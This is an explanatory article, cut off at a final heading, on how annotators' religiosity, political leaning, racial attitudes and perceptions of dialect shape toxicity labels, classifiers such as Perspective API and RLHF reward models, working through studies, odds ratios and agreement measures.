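# How annotators' religion, politics and attitudes shape toxicity labels and reward models

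## What are toxicity labels and reward models?

Toxicity detection software separates abusive text from ordinary text. Publishers use it to moderate comments, and AI developers use it to clean training data and to check what their models write. The software learns from examples that people have labelled, and people often label the same text differently. Chatbots also depend on human judgement. People compare two replies from a model and pick the one they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. Both methods reduce the opinions of a few paid annotators to a number that a computer can learn from, which can lose much of the information in those opinions.

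A toxicity label is one person's judgment of whether a text is toxic, offensive or hateful, given as a rating or a yes/no answer. The person who gives the label is called an annotator, and all the annotators who label a dataset make up its annotator pool.

### From a comment to a classifier

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each earned $1 for rating twenty comments from Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan, shown without the surrounding conversation. For each comment, participants answered the question "How toxic do you personally find this comment?" on a five-point scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". Anyone who found the comment at all toxic then ticked the reasons: a threat, an insult,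 profanity, an attack on someone's identity, or sexual harassment. The whole survey, including questions about the participants themselves, took a median of 13 minutes.

The word "personally" makes the question about the annotator's own reaction, whereas another project might supply a definition and ask people to apply it. In a pilot, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for in a "hateful", an "offensive" or a "toxic" comment, and "toxic" drew the broadest range of answers. Studies that use different words therefore measure slightly different things.

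Five people rated each comment. Kumar and colleagues chose that number after another pilot, which collected ten ratings per comment. For 78% of comments, the average of the first five ratings was close to the average of all ten. Five ratings were too few for the other 22%, even by that standard.

Most classifiers learn from a single right answer per text, so the five ratings have to be combined into one, a step called aggregation. Kumar and colleagues took the median, the middle rating when the five are put in order, and labeled a text toxic if its median was "Moderately toxic" or higher. The other common rule is a majority vote on yes/no verdicts. With five annotators and the same cut-off, the two rules always give the same result.

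A toxicity classifier is a model that learns from many such pairs of text and label to score text that nobody has labelled. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Some of these papers use its scores to filter the text that language models learn from, and others use them to grade the finished models. The service runs only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

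It is hard to tell whose judgement Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, reflects. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotation scheme let annotators apply the label when a comment met only one of these conditions. Jigsaw also did not document the annotators' demographics. So when Perspective flags too much African American English, an outsider cannot tell whether the cause is the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw. Perspective's score, a number between 0 and 1, is not the share of people who would call a text toxic. Researchers use a threshold such as 0.7 to decide which texts count as toxic, often without reporting which threshold they chose.

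### Five ratings, one label

The following example of aggregation uses three comments, with the five possible answers scored from 0 for "Not at all toxic" to 4 for "Extremely toxic".

| | Comment A | Comment B | Comment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ratings | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 4, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Majority verdict (2 or more counts as toxic) | not toxic | not toxic | toxic |
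| Mean | 0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Share of annotators who call it toxic | 0% | 40% | 60% |

Comments A and B get the same median and the same majority label, although two of B's five annotators found it extremely toxic. B and C have nearly the same mean but get opposite labels. B's label would flip if one of the three annotators who did not find it toxic were replaced by someone who found it moderately toxic. Who is in the annotator pool matters most for comments like these.

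C shows real ratings of a tweet that called someone a "weirdo making memes online all day". B shows the sharpest split that five people can produce, which Kumar and colleagues saw in only 0.03% of their 107,620 comments. Milder splits were common. Among comments with a median rating of "Not at all toxic", only 28% received that rating from all five annotators.

The last row of the table is a soft label, which records the share of annotators who gave each answer. It preserves the split on comment B but not who the two objectors were. They might be the only two religious annotators of the five, or they might have nothing in common. A soft label also needs several annotators per text, and a share out of five is a rough estimate of what a thousand people would say. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, describes a field that is moving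 from treating such splits as errors to predicting them, an approach known as perspectivism.

Researchers usually sum up how well a whole pool agrees in one figure. A common choice is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If 30% of all verdicts in a large dataset are "toxic", two verdicts drawn at random from the whole dataset will differ 42% of the time. If two verdicts on the same comment differ 21% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.21/0.42, or 0.5. Raw agreement is higher, at 79%, but much of it would occur by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means that annotators disagree more than chance predicts. Social scientists commonly look for 0.8 or higher and draw only tentative conclusions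 from values between 0.667 and 0.8. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for answers that have no order. Kumar and colleagues used it to check whether people agreed on why a comment was toxic, and the median group of five had a kappa of 0.10.

These figures don't show who disagrees with whom. Five hundred like-minded annotators can reach a high alpha and still disagree with everyone outside the pool. A low alpha can come from two groups with firm, opposing views or from bored annotators choosing labels at random.

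### From two replies to an assistant

Reward models are used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers take a base model, a language model that has only learned to continue text, and train it on example answers to turn it into an assistant that responds to requests. Next, they collect people's choices between replies and train a reward model on those choices. Finally, the assistant writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely.

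Suppose a user asks for a joke about a priest. Reply A is a slightly rude joke, and reply B is a refusal that offers a joke about a parrot instead. An annotator sees both side by side and chooses on a scale, often with five steps from "A much better" to "B much better", as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did. Someone who finds the joke offensive will pick B, and someone who finds the refusal prissy will pick A. Neither is asked whether a reply is toxic, so their judgement about offence is mixed into a general choice, along with tone, length and whether the joke is funny.

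The choice then becomes one line of preference data containing the request, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. Developers often drop the strength of the preference at this point. Lambert gives the example of early work that offered annotators an eight-step scale but trained the reward model only on which reply they preferred. The chosen reply need not be good, since annotators only have to prefer it to the other one.

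A reward model is typically a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single score for a request and a reply. Training raises the scores of chosen replies relative to rejected ones. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two replies' scores into the probability that people prefer one to the other. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), the usual practice is to fit one reward model to everybody's pooled judgements. The rude joke therefore gets the same score for every user.

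When several annotators have judged the same pair, developers can train on the majority's choice or on a soft label, as they can with comments. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) includes reward models of both kinds. When only one person has judged each pair, there are no votes to combine, and disagreement appears only as training records that pull the model in different directions.

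Toxicity labels can also reach a language model more directly, without anyone comparing replies. In *RL-IF* (2026), the reward for the small language model GPT-Neo comes from a hate-speech classifier. The more confidently the classifier marks a text as not hateful, the higher the reward, so whatever the classifier learned from its annotators goes directly into the training signal.

Some methods, most notably Direct Preference Optimization, train the assistant on people's choices without building a separate reward model. AI models also now produce much of the preference data. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much the latest models rely on human versus AI judgements, though leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

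### Religion, politics and morals as survey answers

"Religious annotators" can refer to at least two traits, religiosity and religious affiliation. Religiosity is how important religion is to a person, or how often they practise it, whatever their faith. Religious affiliation is the faith, or lack of one, that a person identifies with. A devout Baptist and a devout Muslim are both highly religious despite their different affiliations. People with the same affiliation can also differ in religiosity, such as a Catholic who goes to Mass daily and one who has not been in thirty years. Kumar and colleagues asked "How important is religion in your life?", with four answers from "Not important" to "Very important", but did not ask which religion. Their results can therefore show differences by religiosity, but not differences between Christians, Jews, Muslims and Hindus.

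The same survey asked about political ideology in a separate question, with conservative, liberal and independent among the answers. Moral attitudes are a person's views of right and wrong, such as how much weight they put on purity, loyalty or the avoidance of harm. Xu and Jurgens class moral values as individual traits of an annotator and political orientation as a group trait. Religion, politics and moral attitudes can overlap in the same person, so a study that asks only about politics may pick up an effect of religion, and vice versa. Kumar and colleagues asked about both religiosity and politics, so they could separate the two statistically. They did not measure moral attitudes, so they cannot tell whether religiosity matters in itself or because devout people tend to hold particular moral views.

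Their results, like those of many studies in this field, are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. Kumar and colleagues found that, with other traits equal, a parent's odds of rating a random comment as toxic were 1.33 times a non-parent's. The matching increase in the share of comments labelled toxic is smaller than 33%. For example, if non-parents flag 30% of comments, their odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Parents' odds are then 1.33 times that, or 0.57, which means they flag 36% of comments, six percentage points more than non-parents.

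An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds. People who had seen toxic comments online before had an odds ratio of 0.78 compared with people who had not, possibly because they had got used to them. A ratio depends on which groups are compared, and one for "Very important" against "Not important" compares the two ends of a scale and leaves out the middle. A ratio for a random comment is an average over all kinds of comment, so it would not show that a group is much stricter about swearing but no stricter about racism.

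### What the evidence has to establish

The claim that annotators' religion or politics shapes an AI assistant requires evidence that annotators with different traits judge differently, that these differences show up in the labels, and that the resulting labels change the reward model. Any of the three may turn out to be false.

Some disagreement arises because individual annotators are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, and they preferred the same reply in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Where they had first called a reply only slightly better, the figure was 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Ten people is a tiny sample, but Xu and Jurgens cite earlier work in which annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*,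 Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF rests on unstated assumptions that people have preferences about replies, that the task captures them, and that pooling recovers the truth when people disagree. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, so the noise does not simply cancel out. They also warn that people may interpret the same question differently. If one annotator counts swearing as toxic and another does not, they may be equally bothered by a comment and still label it differently. A difference between religious and non-religious annotators is therefore meaningful only if it is consistent enough to distinguish from individual inconsistency and differing interpretations of the question.

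Even a consistent difference between groups of annotators may disappear when their ratings are combined into one label. Suppose devout annotators flag more comments than others do. If one of the five people rating a comment is devout, that person's vote decides the majority label only when the other four are evenly split. If three of the five are devout, they can decide the label themselves. The effect on a dataset therefore depends as much on the make-up of the annotator pool as on the size of the difference, and outsiders cannot check the make-up of Perspective's pool.

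Annotators' influence is hardest to isolate in the reward model. It is built from a base model that already reflects opinions in the vast amounts of text it was trained on, so a slant in its scores may have been there before any annotator made a choice. A clean test would train reward models from the same base model on data from different annotators. Kumar and colleagues also measured how people rate comments, while a reward model usually learns from choices between replies, where offensiveness is only one of many things that make a reply better or worse. A difference between groups of annotators that is clear in toxicity ratings could therefore disappear in those choices. Testing this requires preference data from annotators whose religion and politics are recorded.

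## Do religious annotators label more text as toxic?

Religious annotators in the United States label more text as toxic. Kumar and colleagues surveyed Americans and found that those who called religion "very important" had 1.84 times the odds of finding a comment toxic compared with those who called it "not important". There is much less evidence about particular faiths or other countries, and some datasets that look relevant can't be used to answer the question.

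### What the American survey found

Kumar and colleagues counted how many of the twenty comments each participant rated "Moderately toxic" or higher. They then fitted a regression that predicts this count from the participant's answers about themselves. In effect it compares people who differ in religiosity but share the same age group, gender, race, sexual orientation, education, politics and parental status. It also holds constant their views on technology and online toxicity, and whether they had seen or received toxic comments before. (Five ratings for each comment in the dataset would fill 26,905 such sets of twenty, so some people must have done the task more than once.)

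The odds rose with each step up the religiosity scale. Compared with "not important", they were 1.216 times as high for "not too important", 1.572 times for "somewhat important" and 1.840 times for "very important". Based on the standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the last figure is about 1.77 to 1.91. Both ends of the scale were common answers, with 32% of participants choosing "not important" and 31% choosing "very important".

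Politics made little difference. Conservatives' odds of labeling text as toxic were 1.024 times those of liberals, a difference that could be due to chance, and independents' odds were slightly lower, at 0.901 times those of liberals. The regression included both religiosity and politics, so the religious difference does not simply reflect religious annotators being more conservative.

Religion was associated with the second-largest difference in toxicity labels of any survey question, after the one about who is most responsible for dealing with toxic comments. Participants who chose law enforcement had about twice the odds of labeling text as toxic as those who chose the sender.

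These ratios almost certainly multiply the odds that an annotator flags a comment, since Kumar and colleagues describe their results as odds throughout, and the appendix calls every model a logistic regression. On this reading, if 40% of non-religious annotators flagged a comment, a ratio of 1.84 means that 55% of very religious ones would. The main text, however, names a "logarithmic link function", which would make 1.84 multiply the probability itself and raise the 40% to 74%.

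They also modelled the reasons people ticked for finding a comment toxic. The table gives the odds ratios, again compared with participants for whom religion is not important.

| Outcome | Not too important | Somewhat important | Very important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a comment toxic | 1.216 | 1.572 | 1.840 |
| Calls a toxic comment a threat | 1.205 | 1.610 | 1.878 |
| Calls it sexual harassment | 1.232 | 1.557 | 1.674 |
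| Calls it profane | 1.260 | 1.528 | 1.604 |
| Calls it an insult | 1.131 | 1.316 | 1.452 |
| Calls it an identity attack | 1.163 | 1.291 | 1.305 |

The table supports the guess that devout people object to swearing, but religious participants also ticked every other reason more often, and the ratio is higher for threats than for profanity. Kumar and colleagues single out profanity and threats as the largest increases, although their appendix shows a larger increase for sexual harassment than for profanity.

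Part of this may come from a minority of participants who claim many things about themselves and also tick many boxes when labeling. People who identified as LGBTQ+ also had high odds of seeing threats (1.865), as did people with advanced degrees (1.662) and people who had been targets of toxic comments (1.592). These groups have little in common, but participants who agree too readily would produce this pattern. The survey screened out inattentive people by asking them to recall the word "toxic" and define it in their own words, which would not catch someone who reads the questions and agrees too readily. The study doesn't establish how many participants did this.

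### From one annotator to a majority label

Suppose 40% of non-religious annotators would flag a comment. Their odds of flagging it are 0.40/0.60, or 0.667. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.84 gives odds of 1.227 for very religious annotators, which means 55% of them would flag it (1.227/2.227).

Now let five people vote. If each of them flags the comment with probability p, the chance that at least three do is

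10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With p at 40%, the comment gets a toxic label 32% of the time. With p at 55%, it gets one 59% of the time. The majority vote has nearly doubled the gap between the two groups. Mixed panels fall in between:

| Very religious annotators among the five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a toxic label | 32% | 37% | 43% | 48% | 54% | 59% |

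Replacing one non-religious annotator with a very religious one adds five or six percentage points. Panels like those in the table's rightmost columns are rare unless someone recruits them on purpose. If 31% of a pool is very religious and panels form at random, about 18% of panels have a very religious majority, and only 3 in 1,000 are entirely very religious.

The 40% in the example is invented. The ratio of 1.84 is an average over many comments, so the ratio for any one comment may differ. The formula also treats the five votes as independent, which is wrong if panel members resemble each other in ways the example leaves out.

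The choice of a contested comment affects this result most. If only 5% of non-religious annotators would flag a comment, the same odds ratio means about 9% of very religious annotators would, and the chance of a toxic majority rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. For comments like this, the majority vote hides the difference almost completely.

Kumar and colleagues deliberately filled their dataset with contested comments. They drew half of it from texts that Perspective had scored between 0.5 and 0.8, the range where people had agreed least in a pilot. All five annotators gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments, and 7.5% of the comments split them widely. When all five found a comment toxic, they ticked the same set of reasons in only 0.4% of cases. With this much disagreement, a comment's label often depends on which five people rate it. Religiosity would have less effect on labels in an ordinary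 comment section, where most posts are harmless.

### Would a separate threshold for religious users help?

If devout users are stricter, a platform could set the classifier to flag more for them. Kumar and colleagues tested this with Perspective's scores. They looked for the cut-off that best predicted which comments participants would not want to see, for everybody together, for each demographic group and for each person.

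A single toxicity cut-off for everyone had an accuracy of 0.37. Separate cut-offs by religiosity raised this to at most 0.41, a relative gain of 10.8%. Cut-offs by age raised it to 0.44, and cut-offs by politics did not improve it. Personal cut-offs raised average accuracy to 0.68, which Kumar and colleagues report as an 86% improvement, and 71.5% of participants did better with a personal cut-off than with the single one.

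The result for personal cut-offs is probably inflated. The paper describes no held-out comments, so each person's cut-off seems to have been tested on the same few comments used to fit it. Participants who objected to nothing got the maximum cut-off, which makes the classifier almost automatically right about them. The baseline is also odd, because the paper uses F1 to choose cut-offs. F1 ignores harmless comments that are correctly left unflagged, so the best common cut-off flags nearly everything. That baseline is right 37% of the time, and a classifier that flagged nothing would have been right more often.

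The small gain for religious groups is easier to trust, because a cut-off fitted to thousands of people is unlikely to overfit much. A small gain is also what one would expect, since devout users differ a great deal among themselves and moving the cut-off makes the classifier stricter or more lenient about everything at once. Among the hundred comments where Perspective's scores most exceeded people's ratings, 82% contained profanity that participants didn't mind, such as "holy shit, you are perfect!", which scored 0.83. A lower cut-off for devout users would catch more of what bothers them, but also many more comments like that one.

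### A second analysis of the same ratings

Kumar and colleagues' regression does not include a separate baseline for each comment or annotator. Some comments are nastier than others, and some annotators are stricter for reasons that no survey question captures. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed the ratings with both baselines. They fitted one model to each of three random subsets, about 16% of the data in total, and looked for effects that appeared in at least two of them.

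Religiosity mattered only in combination with the participant's answer about whether the comment should be removed.

This apparent failure to replicate is weak evidence against an effect of religiosity, because the regression includes the removal answer, which participants gave about the same comment moments after rating its toxicity. If devout people find a comment more toxic and therefore want it removed, that answer already captures most of the religious difference, leaving little for the regression to attribute to religion. The method also pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, and Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that some might have remained in the full dataset. A fairer test would keep the two baselines and drop the removal answer. Until someone runs it, 1.84 remains the best estimate for the United States, though it is unclear how much of it depends on the simpler regression.

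### Particular faiths

In *Embracing Training Dataset Bias for Automated Harmful Detection*, Schöpke‐Gonzalez, Kim and Hemphill (2025) asked annotators about their religious affiliation, which Kumar and colleagues did not. They had 2,180 annotators in the US judge whether 101 social media comments were harmful, and compared the influence of three kinds of traits on the labels. Institutional affiliations (religion and political party) had the greatest influence, followed by values (measured as political ideology) and then identities such as age, gender and race.

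That ranking supports the view that annotators' religion is worth recording. It does not show that religious annotators flag more, since an affiliation can also make people more lenient. The ranking also puts religion and party in one category, so either could account for much of the result. With 2,180 people and 101 comments, each comment got at least 21 judgements on average, which shows how people divide over it much more clearly than the larger survey's five ratings per comment. But the result depends heavily on which 101 comments the researchers picked. A few jokes about priests or posts about abortion could move religion up the ranking.

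Maurer and colleagues also looked at affiliation, in a collection of social media comments that 1,385 annotators had rated for hate speech. No religion had an effect on its own, but Hindu annotators gave lower ratings to comments with many misspellings, slang words or non-Latin characters. Maurer and colleagues judged this an accident of how the comments were distributed, because more Hindu annotators than usual had received those comments and they tended to rate them as not hateful. Any study that compares religious groups across different texts can produce a false finding in this way, and the risk is greatest for small groups.

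### Outside the United States

Indonesia would be a good place to test whether the American result holds elsewhere, because it has a Muslim majority and several religious minorities who receive a lot of online abuse. For *IndoToxic2024*, Susanto, Wijanarko and colleagues (2024) collected 43,692 texts from around the 2024 presidential election and recorded the religion of everyone who labelled them. The 19 annotators were nine people listed under Islam, four Christians, three Hindus or Buddhists, two members of the Ahmadiyya or Shia minorities and one follower of traditional beliefs.

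The dataset cannot show which of these groups flags more text as toxic. Susanto and colleagues assigned some texts to annotators based on their religion, so a group's share of toxic labels partly reflects which texts it was given. They left religion out of their main test for that reason. Even with random assignment, a difference between a group of nine people and a group of four could be due to one unusually strict annotator.

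They trained separate classifiers on the labels of Muslim and non-Muslim annotators, then tested each classifier on both sets of labels. The scores are F1, where higher is better.

| | Tested on non-Muslims' labels | Tested on Muslims' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on non-Muslims' labels | 0.605 | 0.597 |
| Trained on Muslims' labels | 0.628 | 0.660 |

In the left-hand column, the classifier trained on Muslims' labels predicted non-Muslims' judgements better than the one trained on non-Muslims' own labels. More plentiful or more consistent training data would explain that, but a religious difference in what counts as toxic would not. The result counts against Susanto and colleagues' interpretation that the labels reflect two perspectives, which they based on each classifier doing better on its own group's labels than on the other's.

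The topic of a text seems to matter more than annotators' religion in general. On texts about the Shia or Ahmadiyya, classifiers trained on either Muslim group's labels did about equally well, and the one trained on non-Muslims' labels did poorly. On texts about LGBTQ+ people or Chinese Indonesians, the classifier trained on non-Muslims' labels did about as well as the other two. Every Christian annotator called one text hate speech and every non-Christian disagreed, but Susanto and colleagues found that text by searching for the most divisive ones.

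Susanto, Wijanarko and colleagues (2025) later enlarged the project's pool to 29 annotators, 18 of them listed under Islam, in *A Multi-Labeled Dataset for Indonesian Discourse*. They measured how much more people agree within a group than with outsiders. The largest gaps were for disability, living in Jakarta and belonging to Generation X, not for religion. Only three of the 29 had a disability, so these results may reflect a few individuals more than Indonesians in general. They also found that a classifier predicted individual labels best when it received the annotator's ethnicity, place of residence and religion. Those three facts nearly identify a person among 29, so the classifier may have learned individual habits rather than religious ones.

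A small British dataset fits the idea that people notice attacks on their own group. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit, labelled for hate speech by three Muslim immigrants and three other people. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the Muslim immigrants saw hate and the others did not. But the three were immigrants as well as Muslims, and many of the tweets were about people like them. The dataset therefore gives no evidence that devout Muslims would be stricter about insults unrelated to their own group.

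Leonardelli and colleagues also describe ArMIS, a set of 943 Arabic tweets labelled for sexism by three people: a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman. Some of the tweets are openly religious. In one, the writer tells a man he will unfollow him for sharing a clip of unveiled women, and only one annotator called it sexist. However, the dataset can't show whether religious conservatism affects labelling. If the conservative man flags fewer tweets than the liberal woman, the reason could be his politics, his gender or a personal tendency to flag very little. Having the same three people label more tweets would not help. Separating politics from gender would require several conservative women and several liberal men. Nobody recorded the annotators' religion either, so we don't know whether any of them were devout.

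### What people's own answers cannot show about cause

The American finding is a correlation between two sets of answers in one questionnaire. Something the survey didn't measure, such as traditionalism, concern with moral purity or growing up where people swear less, could make people both value religion and dislike crude comments.

Religion could also affect labels through traits that the regression holds constant. If a religious upbringing makes people worry more about online toxicity, and that worry makes them label more text as toxic, then adjusting for worry removes part of religion's effect. The 1.84 could therefore be too high or too low an estimate of that effect.

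The answer "very important" is a rough measure of religiosity. Someone in a devout town and someone in a secular city may mean different things by it, and it does not distinguish between prayer, belief and belonging to a congregation. Participants also answered the question after rating the comments. Kumar and colleagues warn that the rating task may have influenced how people reported their past experience of toxic comments. Religiosity is probably more stable than that, but even thirteen minutes of reading 4chan's worst posts might move someone from "somewhat" to "very".

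Even if being religious caused annotators to label more text as toxic, it would be a poor guide to how any individual labels a comment. Xu and Jurgens caution against inferring a person's judgement from their group. In the worked example, 45% of very religious annotators don't flag the comment, while 40% of non-religious ones do.

Researchers can't assign people a religion, but they could improve on a single survey by showing the same comments to many people of several faiths and measuring moral attitudes alongside religiosity. They could also vary one feature of a comment at a time, such as a swear word or the group being insulted, to learn what devout annotators are reacting to. Following the same annotators for years would be slower, but it would show whether people label differently after they find or lose a faith.

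## How do politics, racial attitudes and dialect change the labels?

Conservatives and liberals were almost equally likely to call a random comment toxic in Kumar and colleagues' survey, but they often disagree about which comments are toxic. Conservative annotators in the United States are more lenient about racist posts and slightly stricter about swearing, and these differences can cancel out in an average. Attitudes to race predict the labels on racist posts better than political leaning does. The evidence on dialect is weaker and harder to interpret.

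### Three kinds of text

Most toxicity datasets mix racism, insults and harmless swearing. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) instead chose fifteen social media posts that each had only one of three features. Five contained swearing, five were in African American English (AAE), and five expressed prejudice against Black people. AAE is a family of English dialects with their own grammar and vocabulary, spoken mainly by Black Americans. The vulgar posts were harmless, like a complaint about mosquito bites. One of the anti-Black posts read, "Where is white history month?"

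Sap and colleagues recruited 641 Americans through Mechanical Turk, and each rated all fifteen posts. The site's workers are mostly white and lean liberal, so the researchers made a special effort to recruit Black and conservative participants, who made up 13% and 29% of the final sample. Some of their adverts emphasised free speech and others hate speech, which may have attracted people with stronger opinions than ordinary annotators.

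Participants rated how offensive each post was to them, how offensive it could be to anyone, and how racist it was. The first two answers were so similar that Sap and colleagues averaged them into one offensiveness score. Participants then answered questions about seven attitudes. The table shows how each attitude, and political leaning, correlated with the offensiveness scores.

| Attitude | A high scorer would, for example, | Anti-Black posts | Vulgar posts |
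|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | think minorities push too hard for equal rights | −0.513 | no clear link |
| Harm of hate speech | think offensive language harms minorities | 0.451 | no clear link |
| Free offensive speech | put free speech above people's feelings | −0.394 | no clear link |
| Altruism | value equality and social justice | 0.380 | no clear link |
| Empathy | usually understand how a sad person feels | 0.285 | no clear link |
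| Traditionalism | value obedience, self-restraint and respect for elders | −0.206 | 0.252 |
| Language purism | dislike spelling and grammar mistakes | −0.154 | 0.106 |
| Political leaning | be conservative rather than liberal | −0.374 | 0.171 |

A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other can predict. Racist beliefs predict 26% of the variation in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts, and political leaning predicts 14%. For the vulgar posts, traditionalism predicts 6% and political leaning 3%. None of the attitudes had a clear correlation with how offensive people found the AAE posts.

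Most of this disagreement is about degree. On average, White participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.59 out of 5 for offensiveness and Black participants rated them 3.85, so both groups found them very offensive.

### Politics or racial attitudes?

Conservatives scored much higher than liberals on racist beliefs (r = 0.703), so those beliefs might explain the political difference on anti-Black posts. The published correlations are enough for a rough check. A partial correlation measures how two things, x and y, are related when a third, z, is held constant:

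partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) ÷ √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

For the anti-Black posts, the correlation between political leaning and offensiveness scores is −0.02 when racist beliefs are held constant. The correlation between racist beliefs and offensiveness scores is −0.38 when political leaning is held constant. A conservative and a liberal with the same score for racist beliefs would therefore rate these posts about equally, whereas two conservatives with different scores would not. For the vulgar posts, holding traditionalism constant reduces the correlation with political leaning from 0.171 to about 0.05, while traditionalism keeps a correlation of 0.19 when political leaning is held constant. Political leaning is therefore a poor substitute for asking annotators about the attitudes themselves.

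However, the measure of racist beliefs comes from the 1986 Modern Racism Scale, and some of its statements closely resemble the posts. One statement is that minorities have recently received more economically than they deserve, and one post complains about not getting government benefits "just for being white". Someone who agrees with the statement is unlikely to find the post offensive, so part of the correlation comes from measuring the same opinion twice. The labels still depend on annotators' views about race, but the study is weaker evidence that a general prejudice changes how people read any text about Black people.

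Sap and colleagues ran a second study that was closer to ordinary labelling. They took 571 posts from existing datasets and collected six ratings for each, two from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black annotators. The 173 annotators answered one question per attitude instead of a full set. Annotators with more racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive. Political leaning had no statistically significant effect on ratings of these posts, which fits the partial correlation. However, a study of this size could miss a modest effect.

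### How an average hides politics

Suppose that conservatives flag 30% of comments with swearing and 50% of racist comments, while liberals flag 25% and 75%. These percentages are invented, but the directions match Sap and colleagues' results. The overall difference between the groups then depends on the mix of comments:

| Dataset | Conservatives flag | Liberals flag | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
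| Only swearing | 30% | 25% | 1.29 |
| Five comments with swearing for every racist one | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Equal numbers of both | 40% | 50% | 0.67 |

Within the same group of annotators, conservatives can appear stricter than others, more lenient or no different. Kumar and colleagues' odds ratio of 1.024 for conservatives could therefore reflect large disagreements that cancel out, or it could mean that politics mattered little for most of their comments. The regression can't distinguish these explanations.

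In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) measured agreement on 5,000 comments from the same survey. Republicans agreed with other annotators less than random groups did, so party matters for which comments people flag. But Republicans also agreed less with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.185 compared with 0.283 for Democrats. If Republicans shared a distinct standard for toxicity, they should agree with each other more than this.

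In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election for hate speech, conspiracy, sensationalism, speculation and satire. Annotators further to the right labelled more posts as hate speech (a rank correlation of about 0.14) and slightly fewer as speculation (about −0.07). The hate speech result differs from the finding that conservatives are more lenient about racism, possibly because the instructions also counted false statements that damage someone's reputation as hate speech. Right-leaning annotators may have been flagging attacks on politicians they supported.

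The evidence for this pattern is weak. Only 34 people labelled the posts, including three Republicans and six who called themselves conservative or very conservative. The statistical tests also treated about 3,000 judgements as independent, although each person supplied about 88 of them. One or two conservatives who judged posts unusually strictly could have produced much of the trend.

Attitudes towards women also affect labels. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, had 109 people label tweets directed at seven public figures for misogynistic hate speech. Sexist attitudes and political leaning affected how many tweets people tagged and how often they agreed with the researchers' labels. The researchers call this agreement "accuracy", but people with different views of sexism could reasonably dispute those labels.

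### Dialect or swearing?

Sap and colleagues found no significant difference in how offensive white and Black annotators found the five AAE posts. If AAE itself offended white annotators, their ratings should have been higher. Participants with more racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist (correlation 0.089). The correlation with conservatism was 0.076 and not quite significant.

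In the second study, where AAE posts could also contain swearing and slurs, conservatives rated these posts as more offensive and more racist. The political difference in racism ratings was more than twice as large for AAE posts that contained the reclaimed form of the n-word (a coefficient of 0.465, against 0.206 for all AAE posts). A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group it insults now use among themselves, often as a sign of friendship or pride. Conservative annotators may therefore be reacting more to particular words than to the grammar of AAE. But five posts are too few to rule out an effect of grammar. A better test would be to show people the same message in AAE and in standard English, with and without swearing.

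In the first study, white annotators and liberals rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist than the vulgar ones, while Black annotators and conservatives did not. Sap and colleagues suggest that annotators associate the dialect with Black people and that some treat any reference to race as racist. Some annotators may instead have thought a white person was mocking Black speech, since they didn't know who had written the posts.

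What annotators know about an author can change their labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) told some annotators the likely dialect of a tweet or the likely race of its author. Annotators who knew that a tweet was probably in African American English (AAE) were less likely to call it offensive. This is stronger evidence about cause than a correlation with attitudes, because the researchers changed the information and kept the tweets the same. But annotators may also have taken the dialect information as a hint to be lenient, so the experiment can't show which labels are more accurate.

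Recruiting Black annotators may not have the same effect as explaining the dialect. Sap and colleagues' later study compared annotators by race, not by whether they spoke African American English. Some Black Americans don't speak it and some people of other races do, so familiarity with the dialect could matter even though race made no clear difference.

### Labels from the groups under attack

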